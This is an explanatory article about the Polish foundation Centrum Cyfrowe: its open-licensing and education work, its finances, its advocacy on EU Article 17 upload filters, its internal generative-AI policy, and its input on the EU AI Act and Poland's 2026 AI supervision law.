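# Centrum Cyfrowe: a Polish foundation's work on openness, copyright and AI rules

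## What is Centrum Cyfrowe, and how is it connected to Open Future and European networks?

Fundacja Centrum Cyfrowe (the name means "Digital Centre") is a Polish non-governmental organisation based in Warsaw. It works on public access to culture, education and science, on copyright, and on the social effects of digital technology, including artificial intelligence. Its staff run projects with museums, libraries and schools, do research, and press for changes in Polish and European law. It began in 2010 as a unit inside another foundation, Projekt: Polska, and became a separate foundation in October 2015. Its co-founder, the sociologist Alek Tarkowski, stepped down as president at the turn of 2021. By then he had co-founded Open Future, a separate think tank that works on European digital policy.

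### Open licences and Creative Commons

With limited exceptions, copyright law requires anyone who wants to copy, translate or adapt a text, photograph or film to get the author's consent first. An open licence is a standard permission that gives everyone this consent in advance. The author keeps the copyright, and others can reuse and share the work on stated conditions, such as naming the author.

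Creative Commons, an organisation and the international movement around it, produces the best-known licences of this kind. Its tools replace the usual "All rights reserved" with "Some rights reserved" and let authors choose the conditions, according to Centrum Cyfrowe's *Creative Commons*. CC BY requires only that users credit the author. CC BY-NC-ND also forbids commercial use and changes to the work. Authors who want no conditions can use CC0 to give up their rights as far as local law allows. The Public Domain Mark labels works that copyright does not restrict, and anyone who knows a work's legal status may attach it.

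Tarkowski came across the idea in 2003 at a summer school of the Oxford Internet Institute, where he met the American legal scholar John Palfrey. In *About me*, Tarkowski recalls that some months later he and his friend Justyna Hofmokl wrote to the Creative Commons headquarters offering to start a Polish chapter, and headquarters agreed. Creative Commons Poland dates from 2005. Much of its early work was legal drafting, since Creative Commons then adapted its generic licences country by country. Centrum Cyfrowe did not yet exist in 2008, when, according to Creative Commons' *Poland*, Tarkowski and Hofmokl led the public side of the project from a computing centre at the University of Warsaw and Krzysztof Siewicz, of a Warsaw law firm, led the legal side.

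### Advisers to government, and a bill on openness

In 2008 Tarkowski joined the Board of Strategic Advisors to the Prime Minister, led by Michał Boni, where he was responsible for digital, knowledge and cultural policy. He stayed until 2011 and co-wrote the strategic report *Poland 2030*, according to Open Future's page *Alek Tarkowski*.

In 2010, while still an adviser, he started Centrum Cyfrowe with Igor Ostrowski, a lawyer who also served on the board. The centre was an autonomous unit of Projekt: Polska. On the OER World Map, a directory of open education projects, it described itself as a cross between a think tank and an activist group, and as the first Polish organisation to deal with digital issues in this way. Its policy work covered open government, copyright, and the openness of publicly funded resources. It also did social research. *Circulations of culture*, the study it considered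 its most important, looked at how Poles informally shared films, music and books.

Its founders kept close ties to government. Ostrowski became an undersecretary of state in the ministry of administration and digitisation in 2011, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *MAG -bio-Ostrowski*. Tarkowski sat on a council that advised the digitisation minister from 2011 to 2016. These roles gave the centre unusually good access to government for a small organisation, and its main cause had already reached the drafting stage.

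That draft was the Open Public Resources Act, a bill proposed in Poland at the end of 2012. It aimed to apply a single openness rule to as many publicly funded resources as possible, including cultural works. Elsewhere, openness rules had been introduced one field at a time. For example, the US National Institutes of Health had a policy for the research it funded, and the US government had another for its data. Poynder (2013) interviewed Tarkowski about the bill in *Developing a unified rule for openness* and noted that the advisory board on which Tarkowski had served drew up the first concept.

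The bill was difficult to apply to culture. Poland's culture ministry funds films, literature, music and theatre scripts, but often covers only part of the cost. Marcin Wojnarski, a reader who broadly supported the bill, described the problem in a comment under Poynder's article. Commercial investors fund a film because they hope to sell it to cinemas and television stations. If the law obliges the producer to release it openly, they have no reason to invest, so either the film doesn't get made or the state has to cover the whole budget. Academic research rarely has this problem, because nobody expects to recover its costs through sales.

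Tarkowski told Poynder that some people wanted to exclude part-funded works from the law, and that others proposed a threshold, such as 50 percent public money. A threshold would only narrow the problem, because a film with 60 percent public funding still needs someone to fund the other 40 percent. Wojnarski suggested an embargo period before the work becomes open, which fits the objection better because it gives investors time to sell. The bill drew much other criticism too. In May 2013 Poynder thought it unclear how, or even whether, it would become law, and Tarkowski expected any version that passed to be diluted.

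### The separate foundation

The founders signed a statute for an independent Centrum Cyfrowe on 9 June 2015, and the foundation was entered in the court register on 22 October. The organisation dates from 2010 and the legal entity from 2015, so both years appear as its founding year.

The new foundation depended heavily on Projekt: Polska, which supplied PLN 62,000 of its PLN 62,300 founding capital, according to its statute (Centrum Cyfrowe, 2018). Tarkowski, Ostrowski and Szymon Gutkowski gave PLN 100 each. The four founders form an assembly that approves the yearly accounts and, by a two-thirds majority, appoints and dismisses the management board. The board has one to three members and runs the foundation, with advice from a Scientific Council. Tarkowski was at first the only board member.

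The foundation sums up its purpose in four strategic goals, which Centrum Cyfrowe's *What we do* sets out:

- competent users: people should have the skills to cooperate and share online;
- open institutions: museums, schools, libraries and the like should get help in opening up what they hold;
- good regulations: the law should protect users' rights and the open circulation of content;
- the social dimension of technology: research and public debate should take in what technology does to society, from a civic point of view.

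The third goal brings the foundation into arguments about copyright and AI law. The other two, which involve services for users and institutions, account for most of its projects.

Centrum Cyfrowe has changed its leadership structure several times. When Tarkowski stepped down at the start of 2021, Magdalena Biernat and Aleksandra Janus became equal co-directors, replacing a three-person board with a president. They explained in the foundation's *Changes in the leadership of our organisation* that they wanted an organisation that did not depend on the abilities of particular people. Maria (Maja) Drabczyk, a sociologist who had handled international cooperation at the national film archive, arrived in September 2021 to lead the advocacy team. She joined the board a few months later, which Centrum Cyfrowe presented as a move to more collective management.

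The experiment did not last. Centrum Cyfrowe's *Sprawozdanie z działalności fundacji* (2025) for 2022, an official activity report that the board signed in December 2023, lists Drabczyk as president and Aleksandra Czetwertyńska as the only other board member. The report for 2023, also titled *Sprawozdanie z działalności fundacji* (2025), lists Drabczyk as the only board member. She still chaired the board in May 2026.

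Drabczyk both runs the foundation and, as head of policy, speaks for it on legislation. According to Centrum Cyfrowe's *Maria (Maja) Drabczyk*, she belongs to the working group on artificial intelligence at the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The digital affairs minister also supervises the foundation, because its statute assigns that role to whichever minister handles digitisation.

### Open Future

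Tarkowski founded Open Future with Paul Keller in 2020 and became its director of strategy. He describes it as a think tank for the open movement, a loose group of campaigns for open licences, open data, free software and open access to research. Open Future concentrates on European policy, while Centrum Cyfrowe concentrates on Polish public life by training museum staff, working with teachers and librarians, and answering government consultations. The two sometimes publish research together, including a report on Polish language models, but they are separate organisations, and a position signed by one does not commit the other.

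In practice, the division between them is loose. Centrum Cyfrowe has run Europe-wide studies of library lending and of copyright exceptions for researchers. It also answered a European Commission consultation on the EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, according to a notice from the foundation in *Centrum Cyfrowe*, a page in the company directory Compabase.

When Tarkowski left the presidency of Centrum Cyfrowe, he became head of its new Oversight Board, and in April 2024 he still listed a seat on its Council among his current roles. He may have left the Council since then. In August 2026, his biography on Open Future's website included a seat on the board of Wikimedia Europe and an advisory post at another Polish foundation, but no current position at Centrum Cyfrowe.

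Tarkowski has a second link to Centrum Cyfrowe through its statute. A founder who joins the management board loses his place in the founders' assembly only while he serves. Under the 2015 rules, Tarkowski regained a vote on who runs Centrum Cyfrowe when he left its presidency, whatever happened to his council seat. The founders passed a resolution on the statute in May 2023, which may have changed this. Because of these links, the two organisations' positions are not wholly independent when they agree on a policy, though the links don't show that Open Future steers Centrum Cyfrowe.

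### Creative Commons, COMMUNIA and Knowledge Rights 21

Centrum Cyfrowe's international ties differ in kind: some belong to the foundation, others to the people who work there.

Centrum Cyfrowe has both organisational and personal ties to Creative Commons. It calls itself part of the Creative Commons movement and describes its work under the name Creative Commons Polska. It translates the licences, writes teaching materials, and trains people in cultural institutions, universities and charities to use them. It has also co-chaired a conference session with Creative Commons on TAROCH, an initiative for open cultural heritage, according to Eventyay's *Maja Drabczyk*. Tarkowski co-chaired the review that gave the Creative Commons network a new structure in 2017, and he sat on Creative Commons' board of directors from 2021 to 2024.

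COMMUNIA is a European association that defends the public domain (works that copyright does not cover) and argues for wider user rights. Tarkowski co-founded it, and he and its other members spent five years working on the Copyright Directive, including a separate campaign on Article 17, which covers platforms that host users' uploads. People from Centrum Cyfrowe have held senior posts at COMMUNIA ever since. Anna Mazgal was its president while she was head of policy at Centrum Cyfrowe in Warsaw (re:publica, *Anna MAzgal*, 2017 speaker's profile), and Drabczyk is now vice-president (COMMUNIA, *Maria Drabczyk*). The same people have therefore helped to shape the positions of both organisations, though their posts do not by themselves make the foundation a member of COMMUNIA.

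Centrum Cyfrowe does funded work for Knowledge Rights 21, a European programme that library bodies, including the international federation IFLA and the research library association LIBER, set up to widen access to knowledge through changes in law and practice. It became the programme's national coordinator for Poland in 2022, with a grant of €19,902.75, and began a study of secure digital lending, in which libraries lend electronic copies while controlling how many people can read them at once. In June 2023 it signed a further agreement, funded by IFLA and worth €97,785, to examine how copyright exceptions for research work across Europe. It prepared the resulting report, *Barriers to Research*, with the Future Law Lab at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. In April 2026 Centrum Cyfrowe announced a follow-up project with the same university to draw up recommendations for e-lending in Polish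 libraries.

For 2023, Centrum Cyfrowe listed COMMUNIA, Creative Commons, Europeana and EUscreen as its regular international partners. Europeana and EUscreen are networks for digital heritage and audiovisual archives. The 2022 list also included a group on the right to research in copyright law. Neither list includes European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. The lists cover cooperation rather than formal membership, so Centrum Cyfrowe could still be an EDRi member, but they give no evidence that it is.

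### Money and staff

The foundation lives on project grants, and its activity reports show what that means in a lean period.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | PLN 3.00m | PLN 2.38m |
| Costs | PLN 3.37m | PLN 2.49m |
| Income from the Polish state budget | PLN 0.30m | PLN 0.17m |
| Employees | 13 | 8 |
| Pay, including freelance contracts | PLN 1.50m | PLN 1.09m |
| Assets at year end | PLN 0.65m | PLN 0.09m |
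| Liabilities at year end | PLN 1.04m | PLN 0.58m |

About 87 percent of the 2023 income came from EU funds, grants from Polish and foreign foundations, and the foundation's own commercial work, which are reported together. The largest agreement in the two reports is for €231,531 from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to fund RECHARGE, a three-year project on new sources of income for heritage institutions. The commercial work, which includes training and consultancy for museums and other public bodies, brought in PLN 322,000 in 2023 but lost PLN 69,000.

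In December 2023 TikTok agreed to give $10,000 for educational work in the foundation's Open Culture Studio, the team that advises cultural institutions. The foundation also campaigns on the law that governs online platforms, so readers of its views on platforms should know about the donation. The amount equals less than 2 percent of the year's income, too little to make the foundation dependent on TikTok.

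Biernat and Janus had taken over an organisation that reported its largest team and budget to date in 2020 and called its finances stable. Its finances then worsened over two years of deficits. The foundation held more than €116,000 in its euro account alone at the end of 2022, but a year later it reported PLN 322.54 across all its bank accounts. Part of the fall is probably explained by the end of a major project in September 2023, the digitisation of the Zachęta national art gallery's collection. The foundation has since posted financial statements for 2024 and 2025, but its published activity reports, which give staff numbers and name funders, stop at 2023.

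## What has it done for schools, young people and users of copyrighted works?

Much of Centrum Cyfrowe's work for teachers and internet users concerns what people may do with a work without asking its owner. The foundation promotes openly licensed teaching materials for schools and argues that copyright exceptions, such as those for quotation and parody, should be rights that users can enforce.

### Open education

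A teacher who copies from an ordinary book relies on an exception in copyright law. The current Polish limits on that exception come from a July 2024 reform, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o prawie autorskim i prawach pokrewnych* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2024). Schools may copy short works, such as poems, in full, but no more than 25 percent of a longer one. If they share the material online, they must put it behind a login that admits only their own pupils and staff. A teacher can therefore put up to a quarter of a textbook on the class platform, but can't post it on the open web for a colleague at another school.

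Open educational resources remove these limits. They are teaching materials that anyone may use, adapt and share, because they carry an open licence or are in the public domain. If the biology textbook carries a CC BY licence, the teacher may copy all of it, correct an outdated diagram, and publish the new version for other schools, as long as it credits the original.

Unlike the exception, which works for any published book, open resources help only where somebody has made good ones. Centrum Cyfrowe responded with the Open Educational Cooperative (EduCoop, in Polish Spółdzielnia Otwartej Edukacji), a project with its own online course. Tarkowski, then president of the foundation, introduced the course and said its goal was to help people create open digital materials together. He thought that open education in Poland depended above all on teachers' expertise and engagement. The foundation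 linked the project to its work with museums and other heritage institutions, whose collections can supply material for lessons. It also drew on two international networks, the Creative Commons Open Education Platform and Open Education Global.

Tarkowski's introduction also mentions the foundation's report on the conditions and prospects for open educational resources in Poland. The introduction doesn't say how many teachers took the course or what they produced, so it is evidence of the foundation's aims but doesn't show that schools changed. Tarkowski also worked closely with the Polish Coalition for Open Education (KOED), according to his biography on the website of Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions.

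### Article 17 and the upload filter

Open licences cover only works whose authors choose them. Users of other works depend on copyright exceptions. The foundation's best-documented fight over exceptions concerned Article 17 of the Copyright Directive (Article 13 in the draft).

Under the older EU rules, the person who posted an upload was responsible for it, and the platform had secondary liability at most. Article 17 changes this for services that make money by organising and promoting large numbers of users' uploads. When such a platform gives the public access to a user's video, the law treats the platform itself as making the work available. The platform therefore needs the rightholder's permission and is liable for infringement without it.

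No platform can get permission for everything its users might post, so the article offers an exemption. To qualify, a platform must show that it:

- made its best efforts to get permission;
- made its best efforts to keep out works that rightholders had identified to it;
- acted quickly when a rightholder sent a justified request to remove a work, and tried to stop it from reappearing.

The article does not require anyone to install a filter, but a large platform can only keep out a particular song by using software to check uploads against it. Cooperation between platforms and rightholders must not make lawful uploads unavailable, and users may rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Users can also complain about a block.

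These two parts of the article are hard to reconcile. Suppose a student sings new words over forty seconds of the original recording of a hit song, mocking the singer for advertising a bank, and that a court would accept this as a parody. The platform's filter compares the upload with a reference copy supplied by the record company, finds the same backing track and blocks the video. The match is correct, since the music belongs to the company. But whether the video is a parody depends on the new words and their target, and matching the recordings gives no evidence about either. The student can complain, but may win only after the advertisement has stopped running and people no longer understand the joke.

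The platform also has a reason to block too much, because letting an infringing video through may lead to a claim from a company with lawyers and a large catalogue, while blocking a lawful one usually leads to a complaint from a single user.

Centrum Cyfrowe published *Artykuł 13*, an explainer from the campaign, in June 2018, after the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had accepted a version of the text. The foundation objected that the debate offered only a choice between bringing in filters and paying creators, or rejecting filters and strengthening the internet giants. It argued that lawmakers had forgotten the rights of users.

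Rightholders had a serious case too. They complained of a "value gap" in which platforms earned money from music and films that users had uploaded, while the people who made these works got little. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidance on Article 17, published by the Council of the EU, that the old law left it unclear whether platforms were liable for these uploads. Platforms that might not need a licence had little reason to pay much for one. The European Commission (2022) defended the new rules on this ground, saying that they gave creators and rightholders more legal certainty and a stronger negotiating position.

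That is a good argument for making platforms pay for licences, but a weaker one for blocking the student's video, because a lawful parody needs no licence. The main difficulty is that a filter that passes anything with a little new material will also pass pirated films with cosmetic changes, so any workable rule has to set how much change is enough.

### The Court of Justice's ruling

Poland's government asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul parts of Article 17, arguing that they violated freedom of expression and information. The Court dismissed the action (case C-401/19) on 26 April 2022.

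The Court agreed with Poland that platforms would have to filter uploads in advance, and the EU institutions could not name another method at the hearing. The legal commentary *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes the Court's view that no valid alternative currently seemed to exist. Article 17 therefore restricts freedom of expression, but the Court held that the restriction was lawful because it served to protect copyright, left the essence of the freedom intact and came with sufficient safeguards.

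The ruling went against the central claim of civil society groups, including Centrum Cyfrowe, that automatic blocking violated the essence of free expression. The foundation's expert Konrad Gliściński, a copyright scholar at the Jagiellonian University, recalled this argument in *The CJEU dismissed Polish challenge to Copyright Directive (article 17)*, an analysis he wrote for Centrum Cyfrowe three days after the ruling.

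Gliściński nevertheless found much in the judgment that helps users. A filter that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms don't have to block content if they would need to assess whether an exception applies. They need only make their best efforts to stop infringement, but they must succeed in keeping lawful uploads available. A complaints procedure after the event does not replace this duty. On this reading, the student's video should never have been taken down.

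The Court did not say exactly what a filter may block, however. Its Advocate General, who advises it before judgment, had proposed limiting automatic blocking to content "identical" or "equivalent" to what rightholders had supplied, but the Court did not adopt that test. Gliściński still thought it clear that software alone should block only content that was manifestly unlawful or that a court had already found unlawful. That is a reasonable inference, but the Court did not state it, so much depended on how each country wrote its own law.

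Gliściński also credited the safeguards in Article 17 partly to COMMUNIA and its members, though only with a "perhaps", and suggested that the original proposal might have fared worse in court. The text did gain protections between the proposal and the final version, but it is harder to know how much any one group contributed to this.

### What the foundation asked Poland for, and what it got

Poland had gone to court to defend users, but the government's first draft, in June 2022, did nothing to protect lawful content at upload and offered only limited remedies afterwards. The foundation criticised it, and so did business. In *Stanowisko ws. implementacji unijnej dyrektywy w sprawie prawa autorskiego* (2022), the employers' association ZPP expressed surprise that the government had not done more to rule out violations of users' fundamental rights.

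In its July 2022 opinion on that draft, Centrum Cyfrowe had already proposed a detailed scheme to limit automatic blocking. The draft did not become law. After the 2023 election a new government tried again, and its February 2024 version added a rule that platforms could not use automation to block or remove a work unless the upload obviously infringed copyright. Centrum Cyfrowe's *The Good, the Bad and the Missing*, another commentary by Gliściński, listed this rule among the good parts of the draft but recommended that the law define obvious infringement.

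Centrum Cyfrowe (2024), in its formal opinion of 28 February, which Drabczyk signed, defined when a platform could block a file automatically. It could do so only if the file was a copy of a whole work that the rightholder had supplied, either faithful or with only small technical changes, such as a different format or playback speed, and the uploader had not marked it as lawful. Any other upload would stay online while the platform told the rightholder about it. If the rightholder objected and gave reasons, an impartial person would decide.

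Under this scheme the student's parody stays up, because it uses an excerpt and adds new words. A copy of a whole film comes down, even with cosmetic changes such as mirroring. The weak point is that an uploader can escape the automatic block by marking a complete film as lawful. The opinion proposes penalties for rightholders who repeatedly make false claims, but none for uploaders who mislabel files. Human review would also cost platforms money, and the opinion does not estimate how much.

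The bill that went to parliament in May, Sejm's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o prawie autorskim i prawach pokrewnych*, kept the government's own, simpler safeguard, a sentence on automated blocking. That sentence is missing from the text that the culture committee of the Sejm, the lower house, approved on 19 June, and the committee's report, *Sprawozdanie Komisji Kultury i Środków Przekazu* (2024), gives no reason for the deletion. The Sejm passed the law by 417 votes to 18, according to TVP Info, and the final Act of 26 July also omits the sentence. The first changes took effect on 20 September 2024, according to Laskowska-Litak's *Niejednolita nowelizacja prawa autorskiego*.

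| What Centrum Cyfrowe asked for in February 2024 | What the July 2024 law provides |
|---|---|
| Lawful uploads must stay available | Yes, as a general duty |
| Automatic blocking only for full or near-identical copies not marked as lawful | No such limit |
| An impartial person reviews disputed blocks | Platforms may not reject a complaint by automated means alone |
| A fixed deadline for complaints, such as one week | "Without undue delay" |
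| Complaints free of charge | Yes |
| A public body to settle disputes out of court | None |
| A special legal claim for users, which their organisations can also bring | General rules on going to court |
| Exclusion of rightholders who repeatedly make false claims | Not in the rules on platforms |
| Information on blocking practices for users and researchers | For rightholders only |

The foundation won the principle it wanted, but not most of the procedures for applying it. The missing procedures include the one-week deadline, the out-of-court body and the exclusion of repeat false claimants, all of which the foundation took from Germany's existing law implementing Article 17. The items in the "yes" rows are weak evidence of its influence, since the directive already requires platforms to keep lawful uploads available and to handle complaints.

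Klafkowska-Waśniowska (2025), a law professor in Poznań from outside the foundation, reached a similar conclusion in *The long and bumpy road to copyright for the digital market*. She found that the Polish rules follow the wording of Article 17 closely and contain the minimum safeguards, but don't do enough to strengthen users' position against platforms. Outside scrutiny happens only when a user goes to court. She also noted that the 2024 debate was mostly about creators' pay for online use, which may help explain why a safeguard for users could disappear with so little notice.

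The student still has a right under this law. The platform must tell them about the block, consider their complaint free of charge and give written reasons if it rejects the complaint. Polish courts must also read the rules in line with the 2022 judgment. But the law has no clear rule that stops the filter from blocking the video in the first place. Centrum Cyfrowe argued that organisations should be able to sue, mainly because few people will spend time and money on a lawsuit over one video. Gliściński pointed out that creators have collective societies to act for them against mass infringement, and that users need something similar against mass blocking.

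The foundation lost on the teaching exception too. It wanted the exception to cover anyone who teaches without a commercial aim, including museums, libraries and educational charities, but the law covers only schools, universities and research bodies. The foundation accepted that a percentage limit might make sense for teaching, but not for research, because a scholar analysing a body of novels might have to stop in the middle of a chapter. The government's bill set the limit at 20 percent. TVP Info reports that the Sejm raised it from 3 percent to 25, so it must have been lowered in between. The final 25 percent limit applies to research as well as teaching.

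A library may sign a database licence that forbids uses the law would otherwise allow. The foundation also asked for an express rule that such terms have no effect. The government replied that Polish exceptions already override contracts, and the law contains no such rule. Legal scholars disagree, and the foundation knew of no Polish judgment that settled the question. Even if the government is right, there is good reason to write the rule down, because a cautious librarian will probably obey the contract.

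Centrum Cyfrowe has since made its case to the EU again. *Our response to European Commission’s review of the CDSM Directive* (2026) calls for an EU regulation that would give users the same rights in every member state, and for "safe harbours" to protect museums and similar institutions from legal risk.

### Its own rules for generative AI

On 6 February 2026 Centrum Cyfrowe published its internal policy on generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. Staff may use these tools for limited parts of a job and remain fully responsible for whatever they publish.

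They may use AI to transcribe interviews, translate, search large collections of documents, summarise meetings, and draft emails and social media posts. They may also use it to criticise a text, suggest a title, retouch photographs without altering how people look, and write image descriptions for blind readers. They may not use it to produce an entire text, speech or presentation, or to make illustrations from scratch, except in training workshops that discuss such images. They also may not use it to come up with the idea for a piece, and must write the idea down before asking the tool to look for gaps.

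The foundation assumes that any AI output may contain errors, such as references to publications that don't exist, and it is wary of bias and of AI producers' commercial aims. It also mentions AI's carbon footprint and wants staff to keep thinking for themselves. Staff must disclose their use of AI unless it is routine, such as a translation that a person then checks.

The rule on data is harder to follow. Staff may not put personal or sensitive data into generative AI tools, yet the first use on the foundation's list is transcribing research interviews, and recorded interviews usually contain personal data. The foundation distinguishes the office software it pays for from private or open tools, which staff may use only when no confidential data are involved. It may mean to allow transcription in the paid software, but it would help if the foundation said so.

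The foundation writes that it is aware of "wide-spread intellectual property infringement" in model training, meaning the use of works without their creators' permission, and therefore wants to choose its tools responsibly. Training without permission is not necessarily unlawful, because EU law allows some text and data mining without consent. The foundation does not say how it decides which tools are responsible choices, or name any it has rejected. Its staff use Google Workspace, which has built-in AI functions. They wrote the policy in Polish without AI, then used Google's Gemini for a first English translation, which they corrected by hand.

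## What did it ask for in the EU AI Act and in Poland's own AI rules?

Centrum Cyfrowe's detailed recommendations on AI law concern the Polish act of 2026 that implements the EU's AI Act. At EU level, Open Future argued over how the AI Act should treat open models, and Centrum Cyfrowe did not sign that group's position.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly by use. For example, a system that sorts job applications counts as high-risk and has to meet strict requirements. But the same large language model can sort applications, write poems and answer customers, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025.

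### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The organisation that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, for the authorities to see on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
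- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from both documentation duties and don't need a representative. To qualify, they must let anyone access, use, change and redistribute the model. They must also publish its parameters (the numbers set during training), its architecture and information on how to use it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data because, according to the AI Act's preamble, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data it was trained on.

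A university that trains a large language model and posts it online under an open licence must write the copyright policy and publish the summary, but it doesn't have to prepare a technical file for regulators. A company that sells access to an identical model has to do all four things.

None of this relief applies to a model that poses systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The AI Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Besides meeting every duty above, the developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

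### The coalition's case for lighter rules

In 2023 these rules were still under negotiation. The European Parliament had proposed a long list of duties for "foundation models", roughly what the final text calls general-purpose AI models. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* is a joint reply from EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer project, and five other organisations: Creative Commons, the code-hosting platform GitHub, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Open Future, and LAION, which publishes datasets for training AI.

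The coalition argued that open development makes AI easier to check. Its best example is Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into flattering portraits but produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used an open image model trained on a dataset that LAION had published, so a reporter could search the dataset and find pictures that contributed to this bias. With a closed model, outsiders would have seen the bias but not its source. But the example depends on open training data, and many developers publish a model's parameters without publishing the data.

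The coalition had strong practical objections. A quality management system, which the Parliament wanted for every foundation model, requires a finished product and staff who know the law, and volunteer projects usually have neither. The Parliament also wanted developers to keep documentation for ten years, although EleutherAI worked for nearly three years before becoming a legal entity. Open projects often train models on borrowed computers, so only the owners can measure the energy used.

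EleutherAI and its co-signatories proposed basic duties for all foundation models on the market, rather than a general exemption. These duties would cover transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties, such as having a quality management system, would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or passed a threshold. The AI Office, the EU's new supervisory body for AI, would set the threshold and review it as the technology changed.

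### Tarkowski's objection

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023. Tarkowski, speaking for Open Future rather than Centrum Cyfrowe, wrote on Mastodon that it exempted open source from the rules on general-purpose models, "including transparency obligations", and called this "a problem". Because there was no agreed standard for open source AI, he saw a risk of "open washing", in which a company presents a model as open to gain the benefits without being open in substance. Another user suggested that a company could publish its code, keep its training data closed and claim the exemption.

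Open Future's complaint that the rules were too light was mostly consistent with the paper it had signed asking for lighter rules. The coalition had included technical documentation among the duties for every foundation model, and called detailed documentation necessary for any successful open project. The deal exempted open models from that duty, which was more than the coalition had asked for.

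The coalition paper also asked lawmakers to confirm that sharing AI components in a public repository doesn't count as placing them on the market, and it treats trained models as components. But its basic duties cover only models that somebody makes available on the market or puts into service. Read literally, this would let a group post a powerful model on Hugging Face without any duties, which is a wider exemption than the one Tarkowski objected to. The signatories probably didn't intend this, since it conflicts with their statement that the basic duties should apply to all foundation models, but they didn't explain how to avoid it.

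The final AI Act meets part of Tarkowski's objection. Developers of open models must still publish a summary of their training data, so the exemption is narrower than his post suggests, and the Act sets conditions for what counts as open. But it doesn't require developers to release their training data or code. A summary of sources would not have let the reporter search for individual pictures, as LAION's dataset did.

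In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that tighten the definition. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it imposes extra conditions on companies with very many users, as Meta's licence for its Llama models does for those with more than 700 million a month. The developer may forbid especially dangerous uses, within reason, but may not charge for the model or demand users' personal data in return for access. The guidelines address much of the concern about misleading licences, but they don't require developers to publish training data. They are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to use the enforcement powers it has had since 2 August 2026.

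### The joint letter on the Polish bill

Centrum Cyfrowe's own EU-level work includes its 2026 response on copyright and a February 2026 submission on open source. The foundation dealt with the AI Act in most detail when Poland had to decide who would enforce it. The Act applies directly in every member state, but each state must name its own supervisors. Poland's government proposed a new body, the Polish AI Commission, with a Social Council to advise it.

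On 12 November 2024, Instrat, a Polish policy research foundation, and Centrum Cyfrowe (2024) wrote jointly to the digital affairs minister about the second draft of the bill. They welcomed the new body, mainly because they expected it to be independent, but worried that too few of its members would understand how AI models work.

The EU deadline for naming supervisors was 2 August 2025, but the government did not adopt the bill until 31 March 2026, according to a letter to parliament from the data protection authority, UODO (2026). President Karol Nawrocki signed the final text, and the Journal of Laws (Dziennik Ustaw) published it on 27 July as *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026).

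| What the two foundations asked for | What the 2026 act provides |
|---|---|
| A chair who knows AI, not just law | Yes |
| At least three AI experts instead of one | Largely: the chair and both deputies need a record in AI |
| The Social Council recommends deputies, or at least gives an opinion on them | In part: it names one of five people on the selection panel |
| Council seats open to groups whose statutes do not mention AI | Yes |
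| Ethics among the listed qualifications for council members | No |
| Guidelines and advice on assessing effects on fundamental rights | In part: legal opinions and explanations on request |
| The Polish AI Commission, not the minister, recommends best practice | No |

The draft would have accepted a chair with knowledge of "AI or law". The foundations wanted to delete "or law" because a lawyer who specialised in AI would qualify anyway. The act now requires the chair to have knowledge of AI, substantial achievements in the field and three years in management.

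The foundations also wanted at least three members who were experts in designing and deploying AI tools. They preferred to recruit two experts through an open competition and make them voting deputy chairs. The act comes close to this, providing for two deputies who are chosen through an open competition and must meet the same requirements as the chair. The other four members come from the authorities for competition, financial markets, broadcasting and telecommunications, and need no knowledge of AI. Three of the seven members must therefore have a record in AI, though an academic who has never built a working system could qualify. The act does not include the foundations' second option, seats for research institutes such as NASK.

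The experts' votes count for more because the body is smaller. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, the digital affairs ministry, announced that it had cut the ordinary members to four in *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)*, its replies to a later round of comments. It was replying to the medicines regulator, which had objected to the new body's powers over medical devices, and did not present the change as a way to strengthen technical expertise.

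In the 2024 draft, the prime minister appointed the chair's deputies from candidates the chair had picked. The foundations feared that the chair would choose close associates, and wanted the Social Council to recommend candidates instead. Under the act, a five-member panel proposes up to three candidates. The Social Council, the data protection authority and the Polish Academy of Sciences each name one panel member. The chair names the other two, including the head of the panel, and then makes the appointment. This process is more open than the one in the draft, but it also gives the chair the power to appoint, which the draft had given to the prime minister.

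Three members of parliament proposed a different panel with a seat for a nominee of the Commissioner for Human Rights, according to a June committee report from the Sejm (2026). The final act does not include that seat.

The foundations had also noticed that the Social Council can't help choose the deputies until it exists. They suggested that an incomplete Polish AI Commission could appoint the council first. The act allows this, but decisions need five members present. Without the deputies, the commission would have only the chair and four ordinary members, so a single absence would hold up the appointments.

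The draft let foundations and associations propose members of the Social Council only if their statutes listed the development of AI as an aim. The two foundations pointed out that this could exclude them and Panoptykon, a well-known Polish digital rights group. The act now accepts groups that work in any of several fields, including new technologies, "technological justice", human rights, and digital education or culture.

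The act's wording is the best evidence that the letter had some effect. The foundations had described the excluded groups as working on new technologies, technological justice, human rights online, data ethics and digital education. Most of that list reappears in the act, including "technological justice", an unusual phrase in a statute. Another organisation may have suggested the same words, so the match is not proof. But it is stronger evidence than the change to the chair's qualifications, which at least one other group in the consultation also wanted to strengthen.

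The foundations asked for ethics to be added to the list of qualifications for council members, but the request failed. This may matter little in practice, because the list only gives examples and an ethicist who knows AI could still qualify.

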